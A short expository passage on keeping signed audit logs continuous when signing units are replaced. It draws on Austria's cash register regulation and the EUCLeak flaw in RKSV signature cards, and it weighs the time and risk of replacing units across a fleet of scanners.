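A replacement signing unit should continue the old log. BMF's *Registrierkassensicherheitsverordnung* (2015), the Austrian cash register regulation, lets a shopkeeper with a new signing unit skip the start-up procedure if the log still shows the last sale. A scanner's inspector should compare the last record in the scanner's log with the latest checkpoint before letting the new unit continue, because the host may already have shortened the log.

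Sometimes a whole fleet needs new units at once. Many Austrian cash registers used a signature card whose chip had a flaw, EUCLeak, that lets someone with physical access and laboratory equipment extract the private key. WKO's *Ablauf der Bescheinigung für RKSV Signaturkarten* (2025) explains that the chip's certification was due to lapse on 7 June 2025. Longer-lasting replacement cards were not yet on sale, so businesses may use the old ones until May 2027.

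A state might well attack a signing chip in a laboratory to hide a production line, though few shopkeepers would do so to hide the sale of some meals. An inspectorate that replaced two units every working day would need about seven months to cover 314 scanners, and any host could steal the key from its own unit during that time. A second signing chip from another manufacturer would protect the log until the units were replaced.
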